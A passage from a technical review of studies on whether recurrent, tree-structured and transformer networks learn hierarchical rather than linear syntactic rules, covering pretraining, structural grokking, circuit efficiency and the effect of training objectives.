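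This network can also learn linear rules. When McCoy and colleagues trained it on unambiguous examples of them, it reached 100% accuracy for questions and 99% for tense. Its use of the hierarchical rule after training on ambiguous data therefore reflected a bias that different training data could override.

The parse tree helps because the main auxiliary has a fixed place in it. In "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the relative clause pushes "does" further from the start of the sentence, but "does" is still the auxiliary of the main verb phrase, as in "My walrus does move". The other auxiliary, "doesn't", is inside the subject. A network that computes along the tree can process the new sentence much like the simple ones from training. Similarly, "by the yaks" separates "zebra" from "swims" in the word order, but "my zebra by the yaks" is still a single phrase that combines with the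 verb.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether any tree would help or only the correct one by retraining the network on uniform trees, which split off one word at a time from the left regardless of the phrases. Accuracy fell to 5% and 7%. A word's depth in a uniform tree depends only on its position in the sentence, so the tree adds no information beyond word order.

They also gave an ordinary GRU the correct parse as brackets in the text, as in "[ [ [ my yak ] [ does giggle ] ] . ]". The brackets hold the same information as the tree, but the GRU processes them as extra words in a longer sequence. It would have to learn to match opening and closing brackets, and the ambiguous questions don't require this, because fronting the first auxiliary already produces the right answer. Accuracy on questions rose from 1% to 35%, though the GRU still mostly followed the linear rule, and accuracy on tense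 was 0%. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the parse has to guide the network's computation and not just appear in its input.

The ordered-neurons LSTM was meant to make this possible without a parser. It forces some parts of its memory to change more slowly than others, so that the slow parts can represent long phrases and the fast parts short ones. It still scored 5% on both tasks. Dyer and colleagues had already found that it recovers the structure of sentences little better than an ordinary LSTM.

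Clear examples of the hierarchical rule in one construction might help a network learn it in another, where the examples are ambiguous. They would help the learner that Perfors and colleagues described, since it looks for one grammar that covers everything. McCoy and colleagues trained GRUs without attention on questions and tense together, with ambiguous examples for one task and clearly hierarchical examples for the other. Accuracy on the ambiguous task rose only from 1% to 9% for questions and from 4% to 17% for tense.

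They then added auxiliaries to the tense sentences so that the two tasks looked more alike. The GRU's score on questions fell back to 1%, but its score on tense rose to 99%. It probably learned the agreement pattern from copied sentences in the question data, such as "my zebras by the yak do read", rather than learning something general about rules that it applied to both tasks.

### Transformers trained from scratch

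By 2021, large transformers did well on tests of syntax, but they had trained on so much text that nobody could tell whether the architecture or the data was responsible. Petty and Frank (2021) removed the extra data in *Transformers Generalize Linearly* by training small transformers from scratch on four tasks. The models had three layers, four attention heads and vectors of length 128. Training ran for up to 100 passes through the data and ended early if progress stopped. The objective was sequence-to-sequence, so the models learned to predict only the output sentence, not the input.

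All the networks did well on in-distribution examples. On questions in the generalization set, the transformers' median first-word accuracy over ten seeds was 0.03%, with almost no variation between seeds. The best recurrent design, a GRU with one form of content-based attention, reached 32.9%. Like the recurrent networks, the transformers also followed the linear rule for tense.

The other two tasks were new. In one, the network had to insert "not" into a sentence. The training data included "The bird will sing because the cat will swim", where the main verb comes first, but had no examples of negating a sentence like "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing". On such sentences, every design put "not" in the first clause, giving the equivalent of "Because the cat will not swim the bird will sing".

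The last task was to translate sentences into logical notation. In "The boy by the king sees himself", "himself" refers to the boy, but under a linear rule it would refer to the nearest preceding noun, "king". The transformers and GRUs overwhelmingly chose the nearest noun. LSTMs without attention did much better, giving the hierarchical answer a median of 65.8% of the time.

Petty and Frank found no sign of a useful syntactic bias in the transformer architecture, and attributed the success of large transformers mainly to their training data. Transformers were the most accurate networks on sentences like those in training, so their failure on new sentence types wasn't due to poor learning of the training task.

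### What pretraining changed

Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, tested this explanation by comparing transformers trained from scratch with ones pretrained on large collections of text. They used two tasks, each in English and German. The German questions work like the English ones. To turn "Die Hunde, die deine Löwen bewundern können, haben gewartet" ("The dogs that your lions can admire have waited") into a question, the hierarchical rule moves "haben" (have) to the front, while the linear rule moves "können" (can).

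In the second task, passivization, the network turns an active sentence into a passive one. The hierarchical rule moves the object to the front, and the linear rule moves the second noun phrase there. For "Her walruses above my unicorns annoyed her quail", the hierarchical rule gives "Her quail was annoyed by her walruses above my unicorns", while the linear rule gives "My unicorns were annoyed by her walruses".

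The pretrained models were T5 and BART, which had learned from English text, and their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART. During pretraining, a model like T5 learns to fill in stretches of words missing from text. Mueller and colleagues then trained each model further on the ambiguous examples. The scores below measure whether the network fronted the right auxiliary or noun in the generalization set.

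| Network | English questions | German questions | English passives | German passives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM from scratch | 11% | 33% | 5% | 44% |
| Transformer from scratch | 7% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| T5 | 87% | – | 100% | – |
| BART | 96% | – | 100% | – |
| mT5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| mBART | 59% | 82% | 80% | 98% |
| mT5 with random weights (best score) | 50% | 44% | 25% | 50% |

The networks trained from scratch had one layer, and where they didn't follow the hierarchical rule, they almost always followed the linear one. The pretrained models had 12 layers in the encoder and 12 in the decoder, so their size might have made the difference. Mueller and colleagues checked by replacing the pretrained weights with random ones and training for up to 500 passes. The highest accuracy mT5 reached in this training, shown in the table, is well below the average for the pretrained version.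 The randomized models didn't follow the linear rule consistently either, perhaps because they were too large to learn a stable rule from 100,000 examples.

To check whether the models could have learned the hierarchical rule from direct examples in pretraining, Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million English sentences from mT5's training text for statements next to their matching questions. They found 13 such pairs with two different auxiliaries, all of which fit the linear rule. They estimated from the frequency of relative clauses on subjects that all of mT5's English training text contained about two pairs that could distinguish the two rules.

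That makes memorized pairs an unlikely explanation, but a model could still learn from a question without seeing the matching statement beside it. "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" is itself an example of a grammatical question of this type, and Legate and Yang had found such questions even in speech to children. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the pretrained models had probably seen the sentence types in the generalization set. They reply that a model matching familiar patterns shouldn't produce the kinds of ungrammatical sentences these models sometimes produced, such as questions with the main auxiliary in both places.

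Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, asked which features of the model and the text mattered. They first compared T5 models of different shapes. Adding layers helped far more than widening them. When they fitted a line to accuracy against the number of parameters, the slope was 0.70 for extra layers, 0.25 for wider feed-forward layers and 0.13 for longer word vectors. They suggest that higher layers may represent larger phrases, so a deeper network has room for more levels of structure.

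They then pretrained their own models, with eight layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder, on different kinds of text. After pretraining on 5 million words of speech to children, a model fronted the right auxiliary in 73% of test questions. To pass 50%, models needed 100 million words of general web text or of Simple Wikipedia, which uses easier language, or a billion words of ordinary Wikipedia, 200 times as much as the speech to children. Passives were much easier, and the same 5 million words were enough for a model to get 99% of them right.

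Speech to children has a smaller vocabulary and shorter sentences, and Mueller and Linzen couldn't tell which of these made the difference. Adding speech to children to 100 million words of Wikipedia didn't help, since accuracy was 27% before and 20% after. Accuracy also didn't rise steadily with the amount of text, as the same design had scored 46% after 10 million words of Wikipedia. When they compared model shapes, they pretrained each model once and varied the seed only in the later training, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, 5 million words is a realistic amount for a child to hear, which undercuts the idea that only massive pretraining can make a transformer generalize hierarchically.

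### The case for architecture

As of 2022, there was a strong case that the hierarchical preference had to come from built-in trees or from pretraining. Replacing a GRU with a tree network trained on the same data raised accuracy on questions from 1% to 99%, and the tree network also passed the tense test. No network without built-in trees passed both tests when trained from scratch. Transformers failed every task in both languages, and the random seed made almost no difference in Petty and Frank's question experiment. McCoy and colleagues inferred that children, too, need a bias that determines which trees they learn, though not necessarily innate knowledge of the trees, which they might work out from the rhythm of speech or from meaning.

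If tree structure is what matters, a transformer that builds its own trees might do better than a plain one. Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, tested a design that groups neighboring words into phrases and limits attention mostly to words in the same phrase. The phrases grow from layer to layer until they cover the sentence. Ginn trained this model and BERT, an ordinary transformer, to detect agreement errors, using 2,400 sentences that fit both the linear and the hierarchical rule. Ginn then tested them on sentences where the rules disagree.

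The tree transformer scored 66.1 out of 100 and BERT scored 67.4 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. Pretrained versions scored 66.7 and 65.5, so pretraining didn't help much here either. A network that always followed the linear rule would score zero, so none of the four consistently followed the linear or the hierarchical rule.

Ginn found that the trees a pretrained tree transformer had learned were mostly wrong. The model grouped a relative clause into a single phrase in only about 5% of the test sentences, and it usually joined "the" to a following adjective before adding the noun. Ginn suspects that it may simply tend to merge the first two words of a sentence. The result fits the earlier finding that a tree network needs the correct trees, but it covers only one construction and a model with much less pretraining than BERT.

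These results were hard to reconcile with the simplicity explanation, because the training data already contained the reused phrases that should favor a hierarchical grammar, yet the networks learned the linear rule. One could reply that the linear rule was simpler for networks without built-in tree structure, but this is circular if the only evidence is that they learned it.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, offered a way to measure what is simple for a given network. They first train it on the ambiguous examples. They then add the answers that one of the rules gives to new inputs, a few at a time, and record how well the network predicts each batch before retraining it with that batch included. Leaving out a constant for the ambiguous examples, the description length of the rule is

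$$L = -\sum_t \log p_{t-1}(y_t \mid x_t)$$

where $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the inputs and answers in batch *t*, and $p_{t-1}$ is the probability that the network assigns after training on everything before that batch. A rule is simpler for the network if its answers are less surprising.

They applied this to strings such as "aaaabaaaa", where the correct output is "b". The network could learn to output the middle symbol, which they call the hierarchical rule, or the fifth symbol, which is the linear rule. For one-layer transformers, the hierarchical rule had a description length of 4.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the linear rule 35.0. Of the transformers trained from 100 seeds, 69 followed the hierarchical rule perfectly and none followed the linear one. For a convolutional network, which processes short windows of neighboring symbols, the linear rule had a description length close to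 zero and the hierarchical rule over 200 nats.

So even in these years, transformers didn't prefer linear rules on every task. But finding the middle of a string is much easier than parsing a sentence, so the result is little evidence about question formation. The measure is also close to the behavior it is meant to explain, because a network that already follows a rule will assign high probability to that rule's answers.

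Later work changed three features of the experiments on transformers, one of which was early stopping. McCoy and colleagues had ended training once accuracy on new ambiguous examples stopped improving, after at least 30,000 steps of five examples each, or one and a half passes through the data. Petty and Frank also stopped training early, a practice that Murty and colleagues objected to.

Another was the sequence-to-sequence objective, which Ahuja and colleagues identified as common to these studies. Under this objective, even the copying examples require little grammar, because the input already contains the whole answer.

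The remaining feature was depth. The transformers trained from scratch had one layer in Mueller and colleagues' experiments and three in Petty and Frank's, while the randomized models had 12 layers in each half. Nobody had tried the depths in between on these tasks.

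## 2023: the hierarchical rule appears after long training

Murty and colleagues trained transformers on the question and tense data and continued long after accuracy on new ambiguous examples had stopped rising. At the best depth, most of their networks eventually followed the hierarchical rule. They named this late shift structural grokking, after a similar delay in networks that learn arithmetic.

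Murty and colleagues trained decoder-only language models with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 layers, using ten seeds at each depth. These models learn to predict the statement as well as the question. Each was trained for 300,000 steps, with eight examples per step.

They added a third task, in which the network reads a string of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] { } )", and predicts the next symbol. The 200,000 training strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The generalization set contained strings whose pattern of opening and closing never occurred in training. The score was how often the network ranked the right type of closing bracket above the other types when the matching opening bracket was at least ten symbols back. These runs lasted 400,000 steps.

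On all three tasks, accuracy on the generalization set kept rising after in-distribution accuracy had leveled off. If Murty and colleagues had stopped training at that point, as earlier researchers did, they would have reported an average below 40% for questions and below 50% for tense. By the end of training, the averages were a little under 90% for questions and a little under 80% for tense, and several seeds were near perfect.

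Early stopping probably doesn't fully explain why earlier transformers failed. If the average for questions was near 40% at the early-stopping point, it was already far above Petty and Frank's 0.03%, so the differences in depth and training objective probably mattered too.

Murty and colleagues trained networks of different depths and counted, for each depth, the seeds whose accuracy on the generalization set ever passed 80%. On both questions and tense, most seeds passed at intermediate depths, while the shallowest and deepest networks rarely or never did. Qin and colleagues, who took their settings from this line of work, used six layers for questions and four for tense.

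On the question data, networks of all depths ended with similar training losses, so poor fit doesn't explain why the deepest and shallowest ones failed. The training loss was flat from about step 10,000, which makes the late shift harder to explain, because the network changed rules without any visible improvement in how well it predicted the training data. In terms of description length, the number of bits needed to encode the data given the hypothesis had stopped falling. If simplicity caused the shift, the hypothesis itself must have been getting shorter.

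### A shift between two rules

Power and colleagues discovered ordinary grokking in 2021. A typical task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon gets all the training pairs right but fails on the rest, which means it has memorized the answers. Much later, with no change in the training data, it starts to get the rest right.

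In structural grokking, the network already handles new ambiguous sentences before the shift, so it can't have simply memorized the training set. It has a general way of forming questions that gives the wrong answer on center-embedded sentences. Qin and colleagues describe the shift as a change from the linear rule to the hierarchical one, which is more accurate than Murty and colleagues' description of it as a change from memorization to generalization.

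An average between 0% and 40% at the early-stopping point may mean that some seeds had already shifted to the hierarchical rule, or that many followed each rule part of the time. Qin and colleagues later found that some seeds keep switching between the rules, and attributed this to competing kinds of sentence in the training data.

Most theories of grokking explain why a model that has memorized its training examples eventually learns a general rule. To apply to question formation and tense inflection, they would have to explain why a model switches from a linear rule to a hierarchical one when both rules are general.

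### What changes inside the network

Murty and colleagues looked for an internal property that would pick out the networks that generalize. They measured three every 3,000 steps:

- **Weight norm** is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which they adjusted for the number of layers. Earlier work on grokking had linked generalization to particular ranges of this norm.
- **Attention sparsity** is high when each attention head concentrates on a few words instead of spreading its attention over many.
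- **Tree-structuredness** is the degree to which a tree network, like the one McCoy and colleagues tested, could reproduce the transformer's computation.

The last measure comes from Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*. In a tree network, the vector for a phrase depends only on the words inside the phrase. The method therefore looks for the groups of words that the transformer treats most nearly in this way:

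1. Run the transformer on the whole sentence. For every stretch of neighboring words, add up the vectors that the last layer gives to those words.
2. Run it again for each stretch, but block attention to words outside the stretch. In practice, the block applies only above a chosen layer, because this produces better trees.
3. Measure the distance between the two vectors for each stretch. A small distance means that the surrounding words have little influence on how the transformer represents it.
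4. Split the sentence where the two resulting parts have the smallest combined distance. Split each part in the same way until only single words remain, which gives a binary tree.
5. Add up the distances over the whole tree and compare the total with that of random trees for the same sentence.

For a sentence *S* and a tree *T* with phrases *p*, the total distance is

$$\mathrm{SCI}(S,T)=\sum_{p\in T} d\left(v_p^S,\tilde v_p\right)$$

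where $v_p^S$ is the vector for the phrase in context, $\tilde v_p$ is the vector without context, and *d* is the cosine distance. SCI stands for span contextual invariance. The tree score over a data set *D* is

$$t_{\text{score}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{S\in D}\Big(\mathbb{E}_T\,\mathrm{SCI}(S,T)-\mathrm{SCI}(S,\hat T(S))\Big)$$

where $\hat T(S)$ is the tree from step 4 and the expectation is over random trees. The comparison with random trees is necessary because a transformer that ignored context altogether would have small distances for any tree.

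In "my zebra by the yaks swam", for example, a split before "swam" keeps the subject together. A split after "by" creates the group "the yaks swam", which suggests the wrong subject. If the transformer represents "the yaks" differently because of the preceding "my zebra by", the second split will tend to have a larger distance.

The trees describe what the transformer computes, and its attention pattern doesn't have to look like a tree. To check the trees, Murty and colleagues added noise to one word and measured how much the vector of another word changed. In six of eight transformers, noise added to a word in the same phrase had a larger effect than noise added to an equally distant word outside it. Phrases from random trees showed no such difference.

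The match with actual grammar was less impressive. On one set of English sentences, the transformer's trees scored 75.6 for overlap with the correct parses, while trees made by splitting off one word at a time from the left scored 75.2. This simple baseline did clearly better than the transformer's trees on two other data sets.

In the structural grokking experiments, weight norm and attention sparsity rose during training at every depth Murty and colleagues examined. The shallowest networks had the largest norms and the sparsest attention, yet never learned the hierarchical rule. Tree scores also rose in all the networks, but on both questions and tense the score was highest at the depth that generalized best. Networks that failed to generalize still had trees close to the correct parses, but their computation followed those trees less closely than it did in the networks that succeeded.

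This is suggestive, but the comparison covers only three depths per task: the shallowest, the best, and the deepest with at least one successful seed. A random ranking would pick out the best depth on both tasks one time in nine. The result also doesn't show whether tree-like computation produces the hierarchical rule or only occurs alongside it.

Another difficulty is that the 2022 method was designed for encoders, where a word's vector can also draw on later words. In a left-to-right language model, the opening words of a sentence have no earlier context to block, so a phrase at the start has a distance of zero whether or not the network treats it as a unit. The subject, the phrase that matters most for questions and tense, usually comes at the start.

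### Is the hierarchical rule cheaper?

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives the most developed account of grokking as a preference for simpler solutions. A circuit is a mechanism inside a network that produces answers by giving each possible answer a score, called a logit. The network is more confident when the correct answer's logit is further above the others. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces equally large logits with a smaller weight norm.

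Efficiency matters because of weight decay, a common addition to training that penalizes large weights. The total loss is

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{prediction}}(\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where *θ* stands for the weights and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Once the network gets every training example right, it can still reduce the first term by becoming more confident, but larger weights increase the second. Shifting weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one gives the same confidence at a lower cost. Grokking then requires a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorizing circuit but slower to learn.

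Varma and colleagues showed in a small simulation that these ingredients are enough to produce delayed generalization. The simulated network never generalized when they made the general circuit less efficient, and it generalized without a delay when both circuits were equally quick to learn.

They expect the general circuit to be more efficient when there is enough data. A memorizing circuit has to store every additional example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A general circuit already gives the right answer for new examples and doesn't have to change. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical training set size.

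Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113 with one-layer transformers. As the data set grew, networks that had memorized random answers needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while networks that had learned the general method did not. The theory also predicted a new phenomenon, ungrokking. When they took a network that had generalized perfectly and continued training it on a small enough part of the data, it went back to memorizing. As the theory requires, the amount of data at which this happened didn't depend on the strength of weight decay.

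They also looked for networks stuck between the two circuits. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six ended with intermediate accuracy, including one at 83%. These predictions are unusually specific for a theory of grokking, and the results are good evidence that efficiency matters on arithmetic tasks.

To extend the theory to questions, one would treat the linear rule as the quick, inefficient circuit and the hierarchical rule as the slow, efficient one. Ahuja and colleagues later found separate parts of trained networks that follow each rule, which is consistent with this. But the argument about the amount of data no longer works, because the linear rule gives the right answer on every new ambiguous question and so doesn't become less efficient as the training set grows. Without that argument, the theory doesn't predict which rule should be more efficient.

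The argument might still apply to the input sentences. A network that lacks phrase structure may need extra mechanisms for each new type of sentence it has to predict, much as the regular grammars in Perfors and colleagues' study needed extra rules. In that case, the variety of sentence types would matter more than the number of examples. Murty and colleagues didn't vary the size of their training set, so their study couldn't test this.

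The norm results are also inconclusive. In the simulation, the total norm fell as the efficient circuit took over, whereas in Murty and colleagues' networks it kept rising. But efficiency is the ratio of confidence to norm, so a network can move to a more efficient circuit while its norm grows, as long as its confidence grows faster. Testing the theory would require isolating the circuit for each rule and comparing the two circuits' norms at equal confidence.

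Weight decay may also have been too weak to matter. Murty and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer with built-in weight decay, but don't report how strong the decay was. At their learning rate of 0.0001 and a common default strength of 0.01, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by only about a quarter over 300,000 steps. Qin and colleagues list Adam as their optimizer, which has no weight decay by default, and many of their networks still learned the hierarchical rule. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking can occur without weight decay and suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect.

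Weight norm isn't the only measure of simplicity. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained networks on modular addition with other penalties, such as one that favors weights of exactly zero. The networks still grokked, although the ordinary weight norm rose. The delay was roughly proportional to 1/(*αβ*), where *α* is now the learning rate and *β* the strength of the penalty. A rising norm is therefore compatible with a bias toward some other kind of simplicity, but the theory can't be tested until someone specifies which kind.

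The failure of the deep networks is a bigger problem for the simplicity explanation. If the hierarchical rule is simpler because a hierarchical grammar describes the training data more briefly, depth shouldn't matter, since the data are the same. A two-layer network might be unable to carry out the rule, but a ten-layer network has more than enough capacity. The rule might be less efficient in a deep network, or the network might need more than 300,000 steps to find it, but neither follows from the theory. No one had measured how efficiently networks of different depths carry out the two rules.

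### Learning where to look

Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, attribute the delay to the attention heads. They argue that a network can't generalize unless its attention reaches every symbol that determines the answer, which for modular addition means the two numbers. Early in training, the layers after attention memorize the answers from whatever mixture of symbols they receive. The prediction error then falls almost to zero, and so does the signal that would train the attention head to select the right symbols. Learning resumes only when weight decay has weakened the memorized solution enough for errors to reappear.

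Hidajat and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, usually averaging over five seeds. When they held the norm of the later layers at a value suited to generalization but forced attention onto irrelevant symbols, accuracy on new pairs stayed at chance. With correct attention but no control of the norm, the network generalized only partly. Adding a penalty that pulled attention toward the two numbers made grokking happen sooner, and a stronger penalty made it happen sooner still.

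This agrees with Murty and colleagues' finding that the norm alone doesn't identify the networks that generalize. But the mechanism may not apply to question formation. In modular addition, the relevant symbols are always in the same positions, while the main auxiliary can be almost anywhere in a sentence. A language model also has to predict the statement, and its errors there never fall to zero because either "walrus" or "yak" could follow "my". The attention heads therefore keep getting a training signal from the statements after the network has mastered ambiguous questions. If this account is right, a network that predicts only the question should stall for longer.

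### Simple at the start or at the end?

Simplicity has a different role in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023). Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a 12-layer transformer that learns to fill in missing words, on Wikipedia and books. During training, some attention heads specialize in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. The researchers measured how well these heads reveal the correct parse of a sentence.

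This syntactic attention appeared abruptly, during a steep drop in the loss that spanned 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the network began to improve on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. To find out whether this improvement depended on syntactic attention, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that either rewarded or penalized attention between grammatically related words. The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

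| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Penalizing syntactic attention throughout training reduced grammatical accuracy, which does seem to depend on it. But rewarding it throughout made the loss much worse, and penalizing it briefly at the start made the loss slightly better, though this advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is a simple strategy that networks learn early and that can displace other useful ones.

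The paper's evidence that syntactic attention is simple is fairly thin. The paper notes that people can easily interpret it and that a measure of the complexity of the network's vectors fell just before it appeared. However, penalizing syntactic attention caused an alternative strategy to emerge at around 6,000 steps, earlier than syntactic attention does in ordinary training. If networks learn simple things first, the alternative may be the simpler of the two.

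In Chen and colleagues' account, simplicity determines what a network learns first. For question formation, the linear rule would then be the simple one, and the bias toward simplicity would explain why the network follows it for thousands of steps. In the efficiency account, simplicity determines what the network finally learns, so the hierarchical rule is the simple one and the same bias explains why the network eventually stops following the linear rule.

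Both could be true, because a rule that gradient descent finds quickly may still need large weights. But learning speed and weight size are different measures of simplicity, and a researcher who can choose between them after seeing the results can explain any order of learning.

### Delays in ordinary pretraining

Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so they have no fixed training set to memorize before generalizing. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for a comparable delay by dividing BLiMP sentence pairs according to what the model had read. A pair counts as exposed if the critical phrase from either sentence occurs word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. For the pair "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert", the critical phrases are "Paula references"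 and "Paula reference".

They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens of web text. They studied five grammatical patterns, including two kinds of subject-verb agreement, with the 60-million-weight model. Accuracy reached 80% on unexposed pairs 100 to 900 steps later than on exposed pairs, depending on the pattern and the seed. A sixth pattern met their selection criteria but showed no delay, and they left it out of the main analysis.

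Muckatira and colleagues checked that the delay wasn't an accident of the group sizes by comparing it with the delays from 1,000 random divisions of the pairs into groups of the same sizes. For each of the five patterns, the real delay was significantly longer in at least two seeds. The random divisions don't control for word frequency, though. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model may learn sooner regardless of whether it has seen the exact phrase.

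This delay is closer to ordinary grokking than to structural grokking, because the model goes from handling familiar phrases to handling unfamiliar ones, rather than from one rule to another. The training loss was also still falling steeply, from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000, whereas in Murty and colleagues' experiments it had long been flat.

Muckatira and colleagues also measured how many bits the model would need to encode the grammatical phrases from the unexposed pairs. That number fell mostly during the delay and little afterwards. They call this compression, but it covers only the bits needed to encode the data given the model. The model itself could have become simpler or more complicated over the same steps.

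## 2024: the training objective changes which rule is learned

Petty and Frank's transformers followed the linear rule for questions, while most of Murty and colleagues' eventually followed the hierarchical one. Ahuja and colleagues noticed that the studies differed in training objective as well as training time. Petty and Frank's transformers learned to predict only the question, while Murty and colleagues' also learned to predict the statement. To see how much the objective mattered, Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers from scratch under five objectives, in a study posted in 2024 and published in revised form in 2025.

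### What each objective makes the network predict

An objective determines which predictions count toward the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Take the statement "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" and its question. The statement and its full stop are tokens 1 to 10, the marker that asks for a question is token 11, and the question with its question mark is tokens 12 to 21. The language modeling loss covers all of them:

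$$-\sum_{i=1}^{21}\log p(s_i\mid s_1,\ldots,s_{i-1})$$

Here $s_i$ is the *i*th token. The other objectives count fewer predictions.

| Objective | Network | Predictions that enter the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Language modeling | Single stack of layers | All 21 tokens |
| Sequence-to-sequence | Separate encoder and decoder | Tokens 12 to 21 |
| Prefix language modeling | Single stack of layers | Tokens 12 to 21 |
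| Sequence classification | Single stack of layers | One label, "does", out of four auxiliaries |
| Cloze completion | Single stack of layers | Three blanks in the question |

In cloze completion, the network receives the statement and a version of the question with a blank wherever either sentence has an auxiliary: "\_\_ my walrus \_\_ move the dogs that \_\_ wait?" The correct answers, in order, are "does", a symbol for an empty slot, and "do".

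In prefix language modeling, each word of the statement can usually attend to the words before and after it. Ahuja and colleagues mainly used a version with causal attention, in which each word can attend only to earlier words. This version differs from language modeling only in the loss, so comparing the two isolates the effect of training the model to predict the statement.

### Only language modeling works on every task

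Ahuja and colleagues used five tasks: English questions, German questions, passivization, tense reinflection and a new one called simple agreement. In simple agreement, the network trains on single present-tense sentences and is tested on whether it gives "swims" a higher probability than "swim" after "my zebra by the yaks". Sequence-to-sequence training doesn't suit this task, which has no separate input and output. Ahuja and colleagues also left out cloze completion for passivization, because a passive sentence differs from the active one in too many places.

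The researchers trained models with five random seeds for each combination of task and objective. Each run lasted 300,000 steps, or 200,000 for simple agreement, which has half as many training examples. Early stopping therefore can't explain any of the failures.

Nearly all the networks scored close to 100% in distribution, but only language modeling produced high accuracy on the generalization set for all five tasks. It averaged about 76% on English questions and on tense, and close to 100% on the other three. On each task, at least one language-modeling seed reached 100%. Sequence-to-sequence training did well on tense, and prefix language modeling did well on passives, but both did much worse on the other tasks. Apart from these two cases, no seed reached 100% under any other objective.

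Ahuja and colleagues suspect that German questions were easier than English ones because the German data contain more signs of structure. The main verb is an infinitive after "können" (can) but a past participle after "haben" (have), so the form of each verb depends on its own auxiliary. In the English data, every main verb has the same form.

The comparison puts classification at a disadvantage. A classifier that outputs one auxiliary can't copy a sentence, so its training set had no identity pairs, and the training set for questions therefore had no center-embedded sentences. Some of the classifier's failure may come from this missing data, since removing identity pairs also makes language models do worse on English questions.

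### How far the result holds up

The six-layer design for questions came from Murty and colleagues' experiments with language modeling, so it might have put the other objectives at a disadvantage. To check, Ahuja and colleagues separately varied the depth from 2 to 16 layers, the number of attention heads per layer from 2 to 32, and the length of the word vectors from 64 to 1,024. None of these changes brought any of the other objectives up to 76% on English questions.

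Prefix language modeling with causal attention came closest to language modeling's 76%, averaging 60% with 12 layers. Three of its five seeds were perfect, so the other two must have scored about zero. If one more seed had learned the hierarchical rule, the average would have risen by about 20 points, which is more than the 16-point gap. Five seeds are therefore too few to show that language modeling is better than this version. On German questions and passives, prefix language modeling matched language modeling at some settings, typically with more layers.

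The best depth also seems to depend on the objective. Murty and colleagues' ten-layer language models rarely or never learned the hierarchical rule. Ahuja and colleagues found that prefix language modeling worked best on English questions at 12 layers, but they didn't test ordinary language modeling at that depth.

In the 2024 version of their study, Ahuja and colleagues also trained two-layer GRUs, a type of recurrent network, on English questions for 300,000 steps. The GRUs generalized hierarchically under language modeling but not under sequence-to-sequence training. In McCoy and colleagues' experiments, which all used sequence-to-sequence training, a GRU without attention had scored 1%. The language-modeling result weakens the case that only a network with built-in trees can learn the hierarchical rule from ambiguous data. But it covers only one task, and some of McCoy and colleagues'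 GRUs had favored the main auxiliary in questions while scoring 0% on tense.

### A shortcut in the tense data

Sequence-to-sequence training scored nearly as well as language modeling on tense, but a network can get the main verb right without learning the hierarchical rule, so the similar scores do not necessarily show that the objective is unimportant. In McCoy and colleagues' data, the subject of the main verb is always the first noun in the sentence. A network that makes the verb agree with the first noun will therefore turn "my zebra by the yaks swam" into "my zebra by the yaks swims", as the hierarchical rule would. Like the linear rule, this shortcut depends only on word order, but it gives the correct main verb throughout the generalization set.

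Ahuja and colleagues looked for signs of the shortcut inside the networks. They used Murty and colleagues' tree-projection method to measure how closely each network's computation followed a tree. The score rose during training under language modeling but stayed low under sequence-to-sequence training. They also trained linear classifiers to identify each word's category, such as singular noun for "walrus", from the last layer's vectors. These classifiers were 99% accurate for the language model and 50% for the sequence-to-sequence network.

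These results show that the two networks represent sentences differently and cast doubt on whether the sequence-to-sequence network learned the hierarchical rule, but they don't show that it learned the first-noun rule. A more direct test would use verbs whose subject isn't the first noun. For example, in "my zebra that the yaks admire swims", "admire" has to agree with "yaks".

Ahuja and colleagues ran a test of this kind for language models on simple agreement, counting a sentence as correct only if every verb had the right form. A model that always made verbs agree with the first noun would score 33%, and the language models did substantially better. They don't report the same test for the sequence-to-sequence network on tense.

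The high tense score also complicates the explanation of the earlier failures. Petty and Frank's transformers were trained with the same objective but followed the linear rule for tense. They had three layers and stopped training early, while Ahuja and colleagues' had six layers each in the encoder and decoder and trained for 300,000 steps. Depth or training time must therefore affect which word-order rule a sequence-to-sequence network learns, even if neither makes the network learn the hierarchical rule.

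### Why predicting the statement might matter

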